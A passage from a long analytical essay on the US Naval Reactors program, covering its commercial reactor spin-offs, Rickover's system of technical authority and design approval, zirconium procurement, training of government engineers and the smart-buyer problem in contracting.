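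Westinghouse had the most direct route from naval work to commercial sales. After designing the reactor for the Shippingport power station under Naval Reactors' direction, it sold a pressurized-water plant, Yankee Rowe, to a group of New England utilities. The plant started up in 1960. Westinghouse then sold the same basic type across the United States and licensed it abroad, notably in France. Combustion Engineering, which ran the Windsor laboratory, also went on to sell pressurized-water plants.

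General Electric's commercial reactor was a boiling-water reactor, in which water boils in the core and the steam goes straight to the turbine, without the second loop of a naval plant. The design came mainly from experiments that Argonne National Laboratory ran in Idaho from 1953, which showed that a reactor could remain stable while its water boiled. General Electric developed the type in a separate commercial business in California, and its first large plant, Dresden in Illinois, started up in 1959.

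The two lines still shared some origins. Samuel Untermyer, the engineer behind the Argonne experiments, had earlier suggested zirconium for the naval reactor while at Oak Ridge. General Electric's plants also used zirconium alloys around their fuel. So the naval program contributed materials and knowledge of hot water to the boiling-water reactor, but it did not develop the reactor itself.

It is hard to say how much of the companies' later success came from their naval contracts. Westinghouse and General Electric were already the leading American makers of turbines and generators and had sold to utilities for decades, so they would probably have entered the reactor business anyway. General Electric became Westinghouse's main rival with a reactor that Knolls had not designed, which supports this view.

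### Did the Navy lock in the civilian reactor?

The best-known argument for a much larger effect is economist Robin Cowan's "Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in" (1990). Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, pressurized-water or boiling-water designs that use ordinary water as both coolant and moderator. Cowan argued that they came to dominate largely because the US Navy had adopted and developed them early, and that they may not have been the best choice for making electricity.

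The argument depends on what economists call increasing returns. Each new plant teaches builders and operators something, so the next plant of that type becomes cheaper and less risky. A utility choosing between an established reactor and a promising newcomer will tend to pick the established one, which then improves further while the newcomer stands still. The Navy's money started light water down this path before there was a civilian market. By the time gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors were ready to compete, Cowan argued, light water had too large a lead. (Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs fewer neutrons.)

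There is good evidence that the Navy wanted different things from a reactor than a utility would. Gas cooling's bulk counted against it in a submarine but matters far less on land. Rickover seems to have seen the difference. In April 1957 Representative Chet Holifield asked him which civilian reactor he would choose to work on, and he answered, "Gas cooled." The answer is useful evidence for Cowan, but it is only one remark, and Rickover made it to a subcommittee with several members who were clearly enthusiastic about gas.

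The collapse in the price of zirconium also fits the theory well, because naval demand created an industry that benefited later buyers. But the benefit extended beyond light-water reactors, since Canada's heavy-water reactors also use zirconium alloys.

The weakest part of the case is the claim that light water was worse. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who criticized many such claims in the 1990s, argued that an early lead is not enough to show a costly mistake. A critic also has to show that a better alternative was available and that people could have known it was better when they made the choice, which is very hard to do for reactors.

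The experience of other countries is the nearest thing to a test of Cowan's theory. Britain and France both began with gas-cooled reactors, with generous state support. France switched to pressurized water around 1970. Britain persisted, had long delays and high costs with its second generation of gas-cooled plants, and then chose pressurized water for Sizewell B. A critic of Cowan would say that gas lost on its merits. But the history also fits Cowan's theory, because by 1970 the French were comparing their own reactor with an American one that had received far more development. Canada stayed with heavy water and built a fleet that worked, so a country could avoid adopting the American design if its government was willing to pay.

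Boiling-water reactors are also a problem for the strongest version of the argument. The Navy never adopted them, yet they became the second most common type. Naval spending on water and zirconium helped them, but so did the commission's spending at Argonne and General Electric's own investment. Alongside water-cooled reactors, the government continued to fund liquid-metal reactors into the 1970s.

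The Navy very likely gave light-water reactors a head start, especially pressurized-water reactors. The further claim that the world ended up with an inferior reactor because of submarines remains unproven. Proving it would require a comparison with a gas-cooled or heavy-water reactor that had received the same money at the same time, and nobody built one.

### Naval work only

A company with its own reactor business may want different things from a government laboratory than the government does. It might prefer research that helps its next civilian product, or move its best engineers to the commercial side once the Navy has paid to train them. Its technical advice may also favor a design it hopes to sell.

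Naval Reactors reduced the problem by keeping other customers out of the laboratories. Bovey reports that Bettis and Knolls did no work for other government or private programs in the 1950s, and the Naval Nuclear Laboratory still describes its facilities as "devoted solely to naval nuclear propulsion work". The rule kept out other customers more than other subjects, since Bettis worked on Shippingport when Naval Reactors had that job. The rule also could not stop a Bettis engineer from taking years of experience to Westinghouse's commercial division.

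In the 1970s, Rickover also tried to tighten government control over research that defense contractors chose for themselves. Contractors could recover much of the cost of this work, called independent research and development, through their government contracts. Rickover objected that much of it had nothing to do with military needs. In a memorandum of June 21, 1978, he urged the Secretary of Defense to have only experts in a subject judge the proposals and to reject any that were not worth their cost. He wanted the government to fund good research through direct contracts, so that it could supervise the work and keep suitable rights to the inventions. William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, rejected Rickover's plan that November. Rickover could require laboratories that the government owned and funded to do only naval work, but he could not impose the same discipline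 on companies' own research.

The conflict eased when General Electric and Westinghouse left. Bechtel and Fluor are mainly engineering and construction companies, and neither has a line of large commercial reactors to promote. But such companies also have less reactor expertise to offer the government.

Fluor has some commercial interest in reactors. For years it was the main investor in NuScale, which designs small pressurized-water reactors for power stations. Obando notes that the October 2026 award came as Fluor was pursuing more work in nuclear-related markets. Fluor's 2018 contract includes clauses on managing conflicts of interest and on the private use of contract data.

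## Technical authority: how headquarters approved the contractors' designs

Naval Reactors controls its contractors' engineering mainly through technical authority, the power to set requirements, approve or refuse designs and procedures, and decide whether contractors may depart from them. Officials with this power can reject a design that a laboratory's managers want to build.

Naval Reactors headquarters approves designs that its contractors produce. In the early 1950s the Washington headquarters had no drawing boards or test equipment. Engineers at the Bettis and Knolls laboratories did the calculations, drawings and experiments, and headquarters engineers judged the results. Rickover left this work to the laboratories because doing it in Washington was impractical, not because his staff lacked the ability.

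Technical authority also differs from contract administration and regulation. A contracting officer can check that a company delivered what it promised at the agreed cost without knowing whether the design was any good. A regulator judges the design, but somebody else has usually chosen it and has to get it built on time. Naval Reactors both judges the design and gets it built. The outside reviews that Rickover mentioned to Congress were still going on in 2003. A NASA team that studied Naval Reactors' methods found that these reviews covered the classified safety analyses for new plant designs (NASA, 2003).

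### The practice Rickover rejected

When Rickover set up his branch in 1948, both agencies he worked for were moving technical decisions out of Washington. Senior officers in the Bureau of Ships had concluded from the war that the Navy needed too many kinds of complex ships for one office to design them all. They gave most design and purchasing to shipyards and field offices, and left Washington to issue directives, approve general plans and supervise. The Atomic Energy Commission went further and let its laboratories define much of their own research.

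Rickover agreed that laboratories and factories had to do the work, but he did not think the government should take their conclusions on trust. He wanted engineers at headquarters who could argue with the laboratories about reactor physics, metallurgy and shielding. The argument for deferring to the contractors' specialists was sensible, because officials in Washington could not match them in every field and might well make a design worse by overruling them.

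Westinghouse accepted close direction at Bettis, but General Electric's president, Ralph Cordiner, regarded Rickover as one customer among many. In June 1951 General Electric reorganized Knolls and told Rickover only two days before the change took effect. Rickover later described the company's attitude as "Give us money, do not bother us, and we will do the job." Both companies ran government laboratories, so Rickover's formal powers cannot explain why he had so much more influence at Bettis.

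### Nineteen engineers and one director

In 1980 thirteen technical engineers and six project officers reported directly to Rickover. Management textbooks recommended that a supervisor direct no more than five or six people whose work overlapped, and Rickover ridiculed the idea.

Each technical engineer looked after a type of equipment or a subject, such as valves, reactor materials, instruments or refueling. Each project officer followed a class of ship, the shipyards or the prototypes, and had to make sure all the parts came together. A business group of Navy supply officers and civilians handled contracts, budgets and spare parts. The technical sections also had to estimate costs and place orders, so Rickover could compare their figures with the business group's.

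The duties overlapped on purpose, so that a project officer might catch a problem a technical engineer had missed. When corrosion was fouling reactor valves, Yang writes in *How Hyman Rickover Built the Nuclear Navy*, Rickover held four people responsible: the officer in charge of valves and pipes, the safety engineer, the submarine's project officer, and the project officer for the facility where the work was going on.

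This seems to conflict with what Rickover told Congress in 1979, that when several people share responsibility, nobody is responsible. His solution was to hold each engineer fully responsible for his own area and to make the final decision himself. That can work only if the person at the top has the time and knowledge to settle the disagreements.

Later directors kept this structure. By 2003 headquarters had about 380 people, 300 of them engineers, and NASA counted 25 section heads who reported to the director. Section heads generally had only two levels of technical staff below them.

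### From a recommendation to a letter

Suppose that engineers at Bettis want to change the material in a pump. NASA set out the steps that such a proposal had to go through in 2003:

1. The laboratory's specialists review the proposal and send headquarters a written recommendation. They may not ask headquarters to agree to it in advance. If anyone at the laboratory disagrees, the letter must include the objection and explain why the laboratory did not follow it.
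2. The headquarters engineer responsible for that equipment asks other sections for comments, questions the laboratory and decides whether to approve the proposal, approve it with comments or refuse it.
3. The engineer writes the reply and lists the colleagues who must agree to it. These reviewers have to be satisfied that the action is sound in their own field and also suitable overall. Project officers help to check that the list has not left out anyone who should be on it.
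4. The director gets a pink copy of the reply as soon as the engineer has written it, and can put the letter on hold until the author and the section head have answered his questions.
5. If the reviewers and the author cannot agree, their section heads may try to settle the matter. If that fails, the objectors write a dissent, and the director hears both sides. He then decides or asks for more analysis.
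6. The laboratory receives the letter. If its engineers think headquarters has made a technical mistake, they should object again.

One of the 25 section heads is responsible for reactor safety but has no special veto. A dispute about safety goes up to the director like any other dispute.

Three people usually brought a difficult question to Rickover. The technical engineer wanted to know why a component had failed and which other ships might have the same fault. The project officer worried about the schedule, and someone from the business group worried about the money. They had often agreed beforehand on what to do, but Rickover would press them for their reasons and sometimes argue the opposite case. In the early years these meetings could become shouting matches. Rickover took silence as agreement, and if an engineer lost an argument but still believed he was right, Rickover expected him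 to raise it again.

The decision had to be in writing. Engineers could discuss a problem by telephone, but they had to document any official decisions they reached, and nobody could take action by email. For an urgent equipment problem, headquarters could skip the formal letter but still needed the reviews and a written record.

Laboratory engineers stated in the title of a letter what kind of answer they wanted. *Request for Naval Reactors Comment on Proposed Prometheus Space Flight Nuclear Reactor* requested comments on safety requirements for a planned spacecraft reactor. It also requested permission to send the requirements to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so that the rules for the reactor would fit those for the spacecraft. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory's *Reactor Safety Planning for Prometheus Project, for Naval Reactors Information* listed the safety documents that headquarters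 should expect and when they would arrive. The request for permission suggests that headquarters controlled what the laboratories could tell other agencies as well as what they could build.

Nobody could depart from a standard or procedure without a technical review and Rickover's permission. Rickover had at first assumed that industry's standards were firm requirements, but found that manufacturers often treated them as goals. Headquarters' own manuals therefore made "should" as binding as "shall". A shipyard manager with a good reason to do something differently had to convince an engineer outside the yard.

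Headquarters staff could be careless about standards too. Rickover complained that young engineers proposed changing rules without understanding why their predecessors had written them. By 2003 headquarters was encouraging its staff to write "Why?" documents, which record the reasons for a technical decision.

### Pinks, telephone calls and questions

From July 1949, Rickover's stenographers had to give him a pink carbon copy of everything they typed, including unfinished drafts. He read these "pinks" every day and wrote questions and criticisms in the margins. This sometimes let him stop a bad answer to a laboratory's question before it went out. Section chiefs were not allowed to intercept or alter the pinks. When officers protested that they could not keep track of every draft their staff wrote, Yang reports, Rickover replied that it was their job to make sure he didn't know more about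 their sections than they did.

People at the contractors and field offices also telephoned Rickover on a fixed schedule. Around 1980, sixteen of them called every Monday and Friday, the same sixteen and four more called on Wednesday, and nineteen others called on Tuesday and Thursday, for a total of 90 scheduled calls a week. Field representatives had to call even if they had nothing to report, and Rickover might hang up without a word.

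Rickover also kept track of his own questions. Jean Scroggins, the "J-item engineer" (J for Jean), sent each question to the right section on a numbered or labeled slip and made sure someone answered it in reasonable time. Every morning he also received a summary of unanswered letters, showing how old each was and who owed a reply.

The main advantage of this system was that people with different interests sent reports that their superiors could not quietly edit. If a section chief played down a problem, Rickover would probably still hear about it from a junior engineer's draft or a field representative's call.

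More reports did not always mean better understanding. In one case there had been a series of minor problems, and everyone knew about some of them. But neither the field representatives nor the engineers in Washington had worked out that the underlying cause was a manager who was having trouble handling the work.

### The zirconium case

Rickover could approve a reactor design but still fail to get the reactor built if another office controlled the materials. This nearly happened with zirconium, which he had chosen for the naval reactor in December 1947, as soon as he learned that chemists could remove its hafnium.

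*History of the Development of Zirconium Alloys for Use in Nuclear Reactors* (Rickover, Geiger and Lustman, 1975) describes what followed. Lawton Geiger managed the commission's Pittsburgh office and Benjamin Lustman was a metallurgist at Bettis, so all three men were writing about their own success, but their figures are still the most useful part of the story.

In early 1950 Bettis calculated that the prototype reactor would need 30,000 pounds of purified zirconium. The commission's New York office was responsible for buying it and combined orders from several laboratories. In March Bettis asked for permission to get its own supply, but in April the New York office ordered 30,000 pounds from the Foote Mineral Company for delivery by June 30, 1951. Other companies and government plants were to process the ore, remove the hafnium and make some of the metal. Foote would refine it into "crystal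 bar", small bars of very pure zirconium.

By July 31, Bettis had received none of the 30,000 pounds, and Argonne was still waiting for 4,900 of the 6,500 pounds it needed for an experiment. That month the commission gave in to Rickover and let Bettis build its own crystal-bar plant, and in August it transferred zirconium purchasing to his organization. Geiger's office then canceled the parts of the old plan that were producing poor metal. The Bettis plant started up in November 1950 and made about 80,000 pounds, or roughly 4,000 pounds a month, before it closed in June 1952. About half went into the prototype.

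Some later accounts overstate the achievement. Yang's *Rickover's Lessons* credits Bettis with scaling up a novel process to thousands of tons of capacity, but 80,000 pounds is only 40 tons, and crystal bar was the older of the two main ways of making the metal.

The case for Rickover's direct control is good but not conclusive. The New York office's plan had been running for only about three months when the commission changed course, and Foote's deadline was still almost a year away. Bettis also kept relying on Oak Ridge to remove the hafnium and on the Bureau of Mines to supply unrefined metal, called sponge. The commission had wanted to wait for a cheaper process, while Rickover chose to pay more to get metal sooner. A cheaper process did arrive, and by late 1952 manufacturers were melting sponge directly for the *Nautilus* reactor without making crystal bar first. But the prototype reactor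 was ready to ship to Idaho at about the same time, so waiting would almost certainly have delayed it.

Rickover did not want the government to keep making zirconium. At a meeting in Chicago in July 1951, representatives of 34 companies objected to building plants at a fixed price for one uncertain customer. The government later offered that, if it canceled a contract early, it would pay whatever part of the plant's cost the company had not yet recovered. Rickover also insisted on having at least two suppliers where he could.

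| Period | Supplier and product | Price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Typical price of the metal | About $235 |
| 1950 | Foote Mineral, crystal bar | $110, falling to $50, plus the cost of feed material |
| 1952 | Carborundum Metals, sponge | About $13 at first |
| 1956 | Wah Chang, sponge | $9.39 at first |
| 1957–1962 | Three long-term contracts, mainly sponge | About $6 on average |

The real fall was somewhat smaller than the table shows, because sponge is a less finished product than crystal bar. Rickover contributed to the drop by creating the demand, setting specifications that companies could meet, and making the companies compete.

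Choosing an alloy for the *Nautilus* was less orderly. A committee had recommended zirconium with 2.5 percent tin, but by 1952 tests showed that it corroded faster as time went on, so Rickover stopped production. Bettis had been testing an ingot to which someone had accidentally added a little stainless steel, and it resisted corrosion well. On August 28, 1952, Rickover went to Bettis and approved the metallurgists' recommendation for a new alloy, Zircaloy-2, although nobody had yet melted or tested an ingot of it. Production of ingots for the *Nautilus* began the following month.

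Rickover and colleagues present this as a calculated risk, since the people who recommended the alloy had done the earlier tests themselves. The alloy worked, and manufacturers were still using its basic composition in 1975. But Rickover would probably not have let a shipyard use an untested alloy on the same evidence. Because he approved departures from normal practice, he could also accept a risk when he thought the schedule required it.

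Rickover was better prepared for problems with the control rods. The main design used silver and cadmium, but in 1951 he had also approved limited work on hafnium. When he saw poor test results from the silver-cadmium rods in December 1952, he immediately switched the prototype to hafnium. Foote could supply the roughly 3,000 pounds needed in time for the reactor's start-up the following March, because the production method had already been worked out under earlier contracts.

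### Does approval relieve the contractor of responsibility?

If headquarters approves every important design, a contractor may treat the approval as proof that the design is right and stop looking for mistakes. Rickover tried to prevent this by forbidding his engineers to give the laboratories direct orders. The engineers could question, object and suggest, but the laboratory had to propose the solution. Under a similar rule, field representatives told a contractor what was wrong but not how to fix it.

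The contractors began to treat headquarters' suggestions as orders. Sometimes they had good reason to, because headquarters had already decided what it wanted and kept refusing the laboratory's proposals until one matched.

By the spring of 1951, relations between headquarters and Bettis were bad. A telephone call from headquarters about one mistake could lead the laboratory's managers to pull senior engineers off their regular work for several days. Headquarters engineers tended to see every problem as a crisis, while Bettis engineers looked for hidden motives in headquarters' criticism. Fuel elements and control rods were falling behind schedule, and more pressure from headquarters did not help.

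Rickover suggested a "Quaker meeting", in which people from both sides would sit together, in silence if necessary, until they could talk frankly. In June three men from Bettis and three from the government met, and it took them ten days to get past their mistrust. They then looked at a dispute over the control rods. Argonne had designed a complicated set of gears inside the reactor vessel to move the rods in groups. The six men concluded that it would never be reliable and that Bettis should give each rod its own motor outside the vessel.

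This is fairly strong evidence for the objection, at least for the early years. The engineers could evidently judge the design well once they stopped defending their organizations, so the constant pressure from headquarters had probably been hindering their judgment. Rickover tried the same kind of meeting with Knolls in early 1952, but the two sides gave up after a few sessions.

The rules NASA described in 2003 address part of the problem. Laboratories have to form their own opinions because they may not ask for approval in advance, and they can hide their doubts less easily because they must report dissent. But if headquarters changes a laboratory's recommendation, the laboratory cannot be fully responsible for the result. The company also has little money at stake under its fixed-fee contract, though its engineers have reputations and jobs to protect, which may matter more to them than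 the company's fee.

### Can one person decide so much?

Besides reading the pinks and taking 90 calls a week, Rickover interviewed officer candidates, sometimes until after midnight. Staff brought him his mail in the hospital and met him at the dock with more when he returned from a submarine's trials. In 1979 he was responsible for 152 reactors, and he could not have studied every technical decision about them.

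The director did not try to study every recommendation closely. When senior engineers he trusted agreed on one, he sometimes just checked their names. The pink copies also saved him time, because he could stop a letter but did not have to study each one before it could go out. Most of the cases that took up his time were ones that worried him or that his engineers could not settle.

Even so, the system caused delays. Some of Rickover's engineers wanted faster decisions, and he reprimanded those who reached an agreement with a contractor before he had considered it. Field representatives had to guess whether he was in the right mood to hear a recommendation. Some staff left exhausted and bitter.

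Giving one person the final decision can also spread that person's mistakes across the whole fleet. The overlapping sections and written dissents make this less likely, but the director may have to rule on an objection to his own favorite idea, and nobody inside the program can overrule him.

The best reply to the worry about workload is that the system continued without Rickover. By 2003 the director had more section heads reporting to him than Rickover had in 1980, but he spoke with the heads of field offices and contractors at least every two weeks, instead of several times a week. Rickover's successors evidently kept most of the control with less frequent contact.

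### Which procedures survive

NASA found that Naval Reactors still used pinks, overlapping sections, written agreement and written dissent 21 years after Rickover left. A senior Naval Reactors official helped write NASA's account and check its accuracy, so it is a reliable guide to the rules, but a less reliable guide to how well people followed them.

The director's legal authority still extends to new safety rules. Under *DOE-STD-1271-2025*, a safety standard the Department of Energy issued in December 2025, the director of Naval Reactors decides how the requirements apply to naval work. Most other exemptions need approval from the department's nuclear energy office. Naval Reactors also still has field representatives, who have their own section in its *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (2026). The director may still receive a copy of every letter, but this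 is less certain. The program had followed that practice for more than half a century by the time NASA's team arrived.

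## Competence: the smart-buyer problem and the training of government engineers

Naval Reactors headquarters could reject a contractor's design because its own engineers understood the design well enough to find faults in it. Few agencies that contract out technical work keep such engineers, and the longer an agency contracts the work out, the harder it is to keep them.

### The smart-buyer problem

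In *Sharing Power* (1994), Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, argued that governments rarely buy in truly competitive markets, so they can't count on competition to keep suppliers honest, as advocates of contracting out expect. He studied programs ranging from a federal telecommunications system to nuclear weapons production and found that the problems grew as the markets became less competitive. He wanted the government to become a "smart buyer". In *Contracting Fairness* (2016), his testimony to a House subcommittee, he said such a buyer must specify clearly what it wants, choose good suppliers, and check that it got what it paid for, all of which take knowledgeable employees.

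One of his examples shows what can happen without the checking. The federal personnel office hired a company to investigate people who needed security clearances, and based part of the company's pay on the number of clearances. Some employees falsified records, and the company certified investigations that it had not finished. Judging an investigation, unlike counting clearances, would have required someone who knew how to do one.

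Kettl also warned that heavy reliance on contractors could erode an agency's capacity. When a company does the interesting work, the agency's specialists have less to do, and some leave, often for the company. The officials who remain know contracts better than they know the subject, so they ask the company what to buy next. The public management scholars Brinton Milward and Keith Provan helped popularize the term "hollow state" for governments that pay others to provide services. *The Big Con* (2023), by the economists Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington, argues that governments that rely on consultants stop learning how to do things themselves.

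Naval Reactors is the usual counterexample, because it has always hired companies for most of its work and yet kept its expertise. In *An Assessment Concerning Safety at Defense Nuclear Facilities*, Crawford (1996) contrasted it with the rest of the Department of Energy. He wrote that the department had too few officials, both in Washington and in the field, who could judge its contractors' technical work. John Crawford sat on the board that Congress created in 1988 to oversee safety at the department's defense nuclear sites. In 1993 the board asked the department to compare each technical official's qualifications with the demands of the job. The department should have finished the comparisons by the end of 1995, but it was only starting them then.

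Krahn's *Naval Reactors (NR)*, published with Crawford's paper, distinguishes the department's "management oversight" from the "technical direction" that Naval Reactors gave. Naval Reactors wanted its engineers to be as good as the contractors' best.

Crawford and Krahn had both worked for Naval Reactors, and Krahn helped organize Crawford's paper, so their opinions are not independent. Their criticism of the department is better supported, because a National Research Council committee found in 1987 that the department relied almost entirely on its contractors to identify safety concerns.

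Crawford also reported that critics in the department and its laboratories said technical direction stifled imagination, cost too much, and let less able officials second-guess better engineers. He rejected these criticisms, replying that secrecy had hidden safety problems from the public, including major fires at plutonium plants. This is a good answer about safety, but it doesn't settle whether close direction makes a laboratory less inventive.

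Crawford saw a similar problem with his own board. Its experts were making up for the department's shortage of engineers, and he worried that if they did too much, the department would have less reason to hire its own. Outside reviewers can find mistakes, but an agency that relies on them for its judgment is still not a smart buyer.

### Engineers for a new field

In 1948 very few engineers knew anything about reactors, so Rickover could not simply hire a competent staff. He got back only some of the group he had led at Oak Ridge. The first new officers were Robert Laney, Archie Kelley and Jack LaSpada, who had all done graduate work in naval construction and engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rickover approved an 854-hour course of private study for them, at 16 hours a week for about a year. They spent those hours working through advanced textbooks in physics and engineering,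 and they also visited Atomic Energy Commission sites in additional time.

Yang writes that Rickover demanded this of every officer and engineer he hired. Hewlett and Duncan describe it only as the plan for the three officers, and add that private study could not train as many people as the program would need.

Rickover therefore turned to MIT. Two of his officers visited in January 1949, and in June the institute began an extra year of nuclear physics and engineering for graduates of its naval course. Rickover kept in touch with the students, checked that their theses would be useful to him, and used their reports to propose changes to the curriculum. Crawford was in the first class.

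Civilians could train at the Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology, which Rickover planned with Alvin Weinberg, the research director at Oak Ridge. Rickover wanted the school to teach more reactor technology and less nuclear physics than he had been taught at Oak Ridge in 1946. He picked most of the first class of twenty. He also persuaded Electric Boat to send two engineers, because the company would probably help build one of the first nuclear submarines.

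Enrollment soon rose to 120. Within six years the school had trained 34 people for Rickover's office, 22 from other parts of the Bureau of Ships and the naval shipyards, and 60 from the contractors. Rickover evidently wanted his engineers to know enough to argue with the contractors, not to know things the contractors didn't. Well-trained contractors were also more likely to submit good designs.

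In the office, senior engineers also gave their juniors classes in reactor theory, shielding and mathematics, and there was a course in nuclear terminology for clerks and secretaries.

### The Bettis Reactor Engineering School

By 1980 a new engineer spent the first six to twelve months in Washington, learning on the job and taking a ten-week course taught by the technical sections. The engineer then spent about six months at the Bettis Reactor Engineering School, which the Bettis laboratory ran.

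Students began with six weeks of applied nuclear physics, which they needed for reactor theory, plant control and shielding design. They also took mathematics, statistics, heat transfer and fluid flow, structural mechanics, and the design of reactors and power plants. Duncan gives the total as more than 560 class hours, at an average of 25 a week. Each hour of lecture required two hours of work outside class, so 25 hours of lectures would have meant a 75-hour week. Students took frequent tests and a final examination, and some local universities gave graduate credit for the certificate.

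The course ended with a project to design a naval reactor. According to Krahn, students received performance requirements and had to produce the mechanical design, heat and coolant flow calculations, and safety analysis. The reactor had to shut down safely even if one control rod stuck outside the core. Afterwards the students worked shifts at a prototype for three weeks and spent two weeks at a shipyard. The project was probably the best preparation for headquarters work, because an engineer who has made design compromises knows where to look for them in someone else's work.

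The school had only a small permanent staff, and working engineers from the laboratory did most of the teaching. A contractor's employees therefore taught the officials who would later approve or refuse that contractor's designs, and students might pick up the laboratory's assumptions along with its methods. Naval Reactors had some protection against this because its director supervised the laboratory, students arrived with months of headquarters experience, and they returned to an office where other sections would question their work. These protections would do little to catch a mistake that headquarters and Bettis shared.

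The school still exists in much the same form. *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers* (Maxfield, 2024) describes a five-month course that engineers take about a year after joining. The U.S. Navy's recruiting page, *Naval Reactors Engineer*, gives the length as six months. Graduates can also count the course toward a master's degree through the Naval Postgraduate School's *Naval Reactors-Mechanical/Electrical Engineering Program*, which gives credit for four Bettis courses and accepts the design project in place of a thesis. Naval officers and civilians can both finish the mechanical engineering degree with four more distance-learning courses.

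### Ship's officers and the interviews

The officers who run reactors at sea train separately. NAVSEA's *History* records that the first crew of the *Nautilus* went to Bettis in July 1952. The Navy opened its own Nuclear Power School in January 1956, and the two kinds of training have had different aims since then.

| | Headquarters engineer | Ship's officer |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Judge designs and procedures | Run the plant safely |
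| Usual academic standard | Top tenth of the class | Top half of the class |
| Classroom | Ten weeks in Washington, then about six months at Bettis | Six months at Nuclear Power School |
| Practical training | Three weeks at a prototype, two at a shipyard | Six months at a prototype |
| Hardest test | Designing a reactor | Qualifying on every watch station, including those of enlisted sailors |

Rickover interviewed candidates for both jobs. Crawford, who assembled the files as deputy manager in the early 1960s, described the process in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*. Three senior staff members each questioned the candidate and wrote an assessment without comparing notes. Rickover then held his own interview, which was often rude and unpredictable, but he usually followed the staff members' consensus.

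The interviews could reveal what the Navy's personnel reports left out. One officer with uniformly outstanding reports was due to train as second-in-command of the carrier *Enterprise*, but all three interviewers thought him dull and unqualified. Crawford telephoned the commander who had rated him. The commander admitted that he had not thought much of the officer but hadn't wanted to spoil his record.

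Beach was much harsher about the interviews in his foreword to Duncan's book. He thought Rickover used them to assert his dominance, and he rated the rejected candidates as highly as the accepted ones. If Beach was right, most of the useful selection happened in the earlier screening.

### Why Rickover wanted people to stay

Rickover's first staff included several experienced outsiders, among them the chemist Jack Kyger and the shielding engineer Theodore Rockwell, both from Oak Ridge. He also relied heavily on the Navy's engineering officers, but the Navy reassigned its officers every three or four years, which he thought was too short a time for anyone to master nuclear work. He won extensions for his officers, but Krahn writes that these ruined their chances of promotion. Some resigned from the Navy and stayed on as civilians, while others left the program. By about 1960 the number of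 volunteers had dropped sharply.

University graduates took their place. In 1957 Rickover asked the professors who ran naval officer training at the best universities to recommend their top students, and he took about twenty of roughly two dozen. Recruits had to stay in the Navy and the program for four or five years, after which the good ones might get an offer to remain. Duncan says enough accepted to keep the organization going, but never enough to give Rickover a surplus. He recruited young supply officers for his business group in much the same way, so the people who handled contracts also spent their early careers in the program.

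Once he had this supply, Rickover refused to hire experienced people from universities, engineering companies or other parts of the government. Duncan lists only three exceptions: a physicist who had worked for one of the program's contractors, a lawyer brought in for a difficult case, and a State Department official.

Rickover explained why he valued long service in a September 1979 article for the first issue of *Management*, a federal magazine. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints it in full. Rickover wrote it reluctantly because he did not believe that anyone could learn management from an article. He objected to the idea that someone who can handle people can run any program without understanding the work. Such managers, he complained, moved easily from job to job and could blame their subordinates or predecessors when trouble came.

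The first of his nine principles was "ownership". People should feel that they own a job and will keep it indefinitely, because someone looking for the next job will neglect problems that take years to appear. Staying also preserves an organization's memory of why it did things. The other principles included attention to detail, independent checking, written records and facing the facts.

Rickover recognized that feeling ownership of a project conflicts with facing the facts about it, because people who have spent years on a project find it hard to admit that it has failed. He wrote that a manager must be ready to "kill his own child", and he called the manager a trustee, not an owner. His solution was self-discipline and outside checks, but few people on a staff hired young and trained in one place have seen another way of working.

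Rickover's engineers tended to stay in the organization but change jobs within it. James Vaughan ran four sections in turn, starting with valves, before he became deputy director. Hewlett and Duncan write that Rickover would often give people far more responsibility than they had ever had, and take it away if they failed. The chance to take on that much responsibility was probably a good reason for an ambitious young engineer to stay.

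### Could another agency build such a staff?

Military conscription may have helped Naval Reactors recruit engineers. Young American men could be drafted until 1973, and although Rickover took only volunteers, some may have chosen a naval engineering post in Washington to avoid a worse assignment. He also found fewer good candidates when leading universities closed their naval training units. But Naval Reactors could manage without the draft. Its headquarters kept up its numbers long after the draft ended, and was slightly larger in 2003 than in 1980. The required years of service, which survived the draft, probably mattered more, because they gave the office time to benefit from its training.

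The prestige of the nuclear submarine doesn't explain much either. Laney applied to join before the program had built anything. Around 1960, nuclear submarines were already famous, but the program was short of volunteers because that fame didn't make up for a promotion system that punished officers for staying.

The effect of pay is harder to judge. The law allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to hire and pay people outside the normal civil service rules when it thought this necessary. But Hewlett and Duncan report that Rickover's office invented job titles only to justify civil service grades, so ordinary pay scales must have covered at least part of the staff. The office also attracted people with free graduate education, which few employers could match in a field this new.

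Rickover was probably essential at the start. He chose the students, shaped the courses and won the extended tours, often against the Navy's wishes. But the training did not depend on him for long. Crawford judged that the program was still highly effective ten years after Rickover left, and by 1996 the interviews had hardly changed. In February 2024, 42 years after he left, five new headquarters engineers who had just finished at Bettis spent two weeks at Puget Sound Naval Shipyard.

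That visit is good evidence that recruitment continues, but neither the shipyard's account nor the Navy's recruiting page gives the share of engineers who stay after their first term. That figure would matter most to anyone copying the system. The recruiting page does promise rapid advancement to greater responsibility, so the Navy still seems to offer what kept people in Rickover's time.

Two other conditions would be hard to copy. Naval Reactors needed just a few hundred people at headquarters, so it could hire only from the top tenth of a class. A large department could not do that for every technical post. The Navy's reactors have also changed slowly enough that a course taken at 23 stays useful for decades, but an AI specialist would have to relearn much of the subject every few years.

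A new agency also could not start with Rickover's rule against hiring experienced outsiders. He adopted it only after hiring them for about a decade, when he had enough senior engineers to teach the young ones.

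## Independence: resident inspectors, cost claims and gifts

An engineer who understands a design well may still go easy on the company that made it. Independence here means the ability to judge a supplier without sharing its interests. It is hardest to keep for people who work every day among the supplier's staff, and Naval Reactors put its inspectors in that position.

### Inspectors on the contractor's premises

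In 1980, Rickover had seventeen field offices. The two at the laboratories were the largest, with 68 people at Bettis and 61 at Knolls. Each had an administrative side for money and contracts and a technical side for test procedures and similar matters. Most other offices were much smaller; the field representative at the Norfolk Naval Shipyard, for example, had five assistants.

Duncan considers the shipyard post one of the toughest in the program. A representative could see for himself at the waterfront why a ship was late, and the yard's managers usually had a reasonable explanation. They might add that only he and they understood what was holding up the work. In Rickover's view, a representative who accepted this was making a judgment that belonged to the director.

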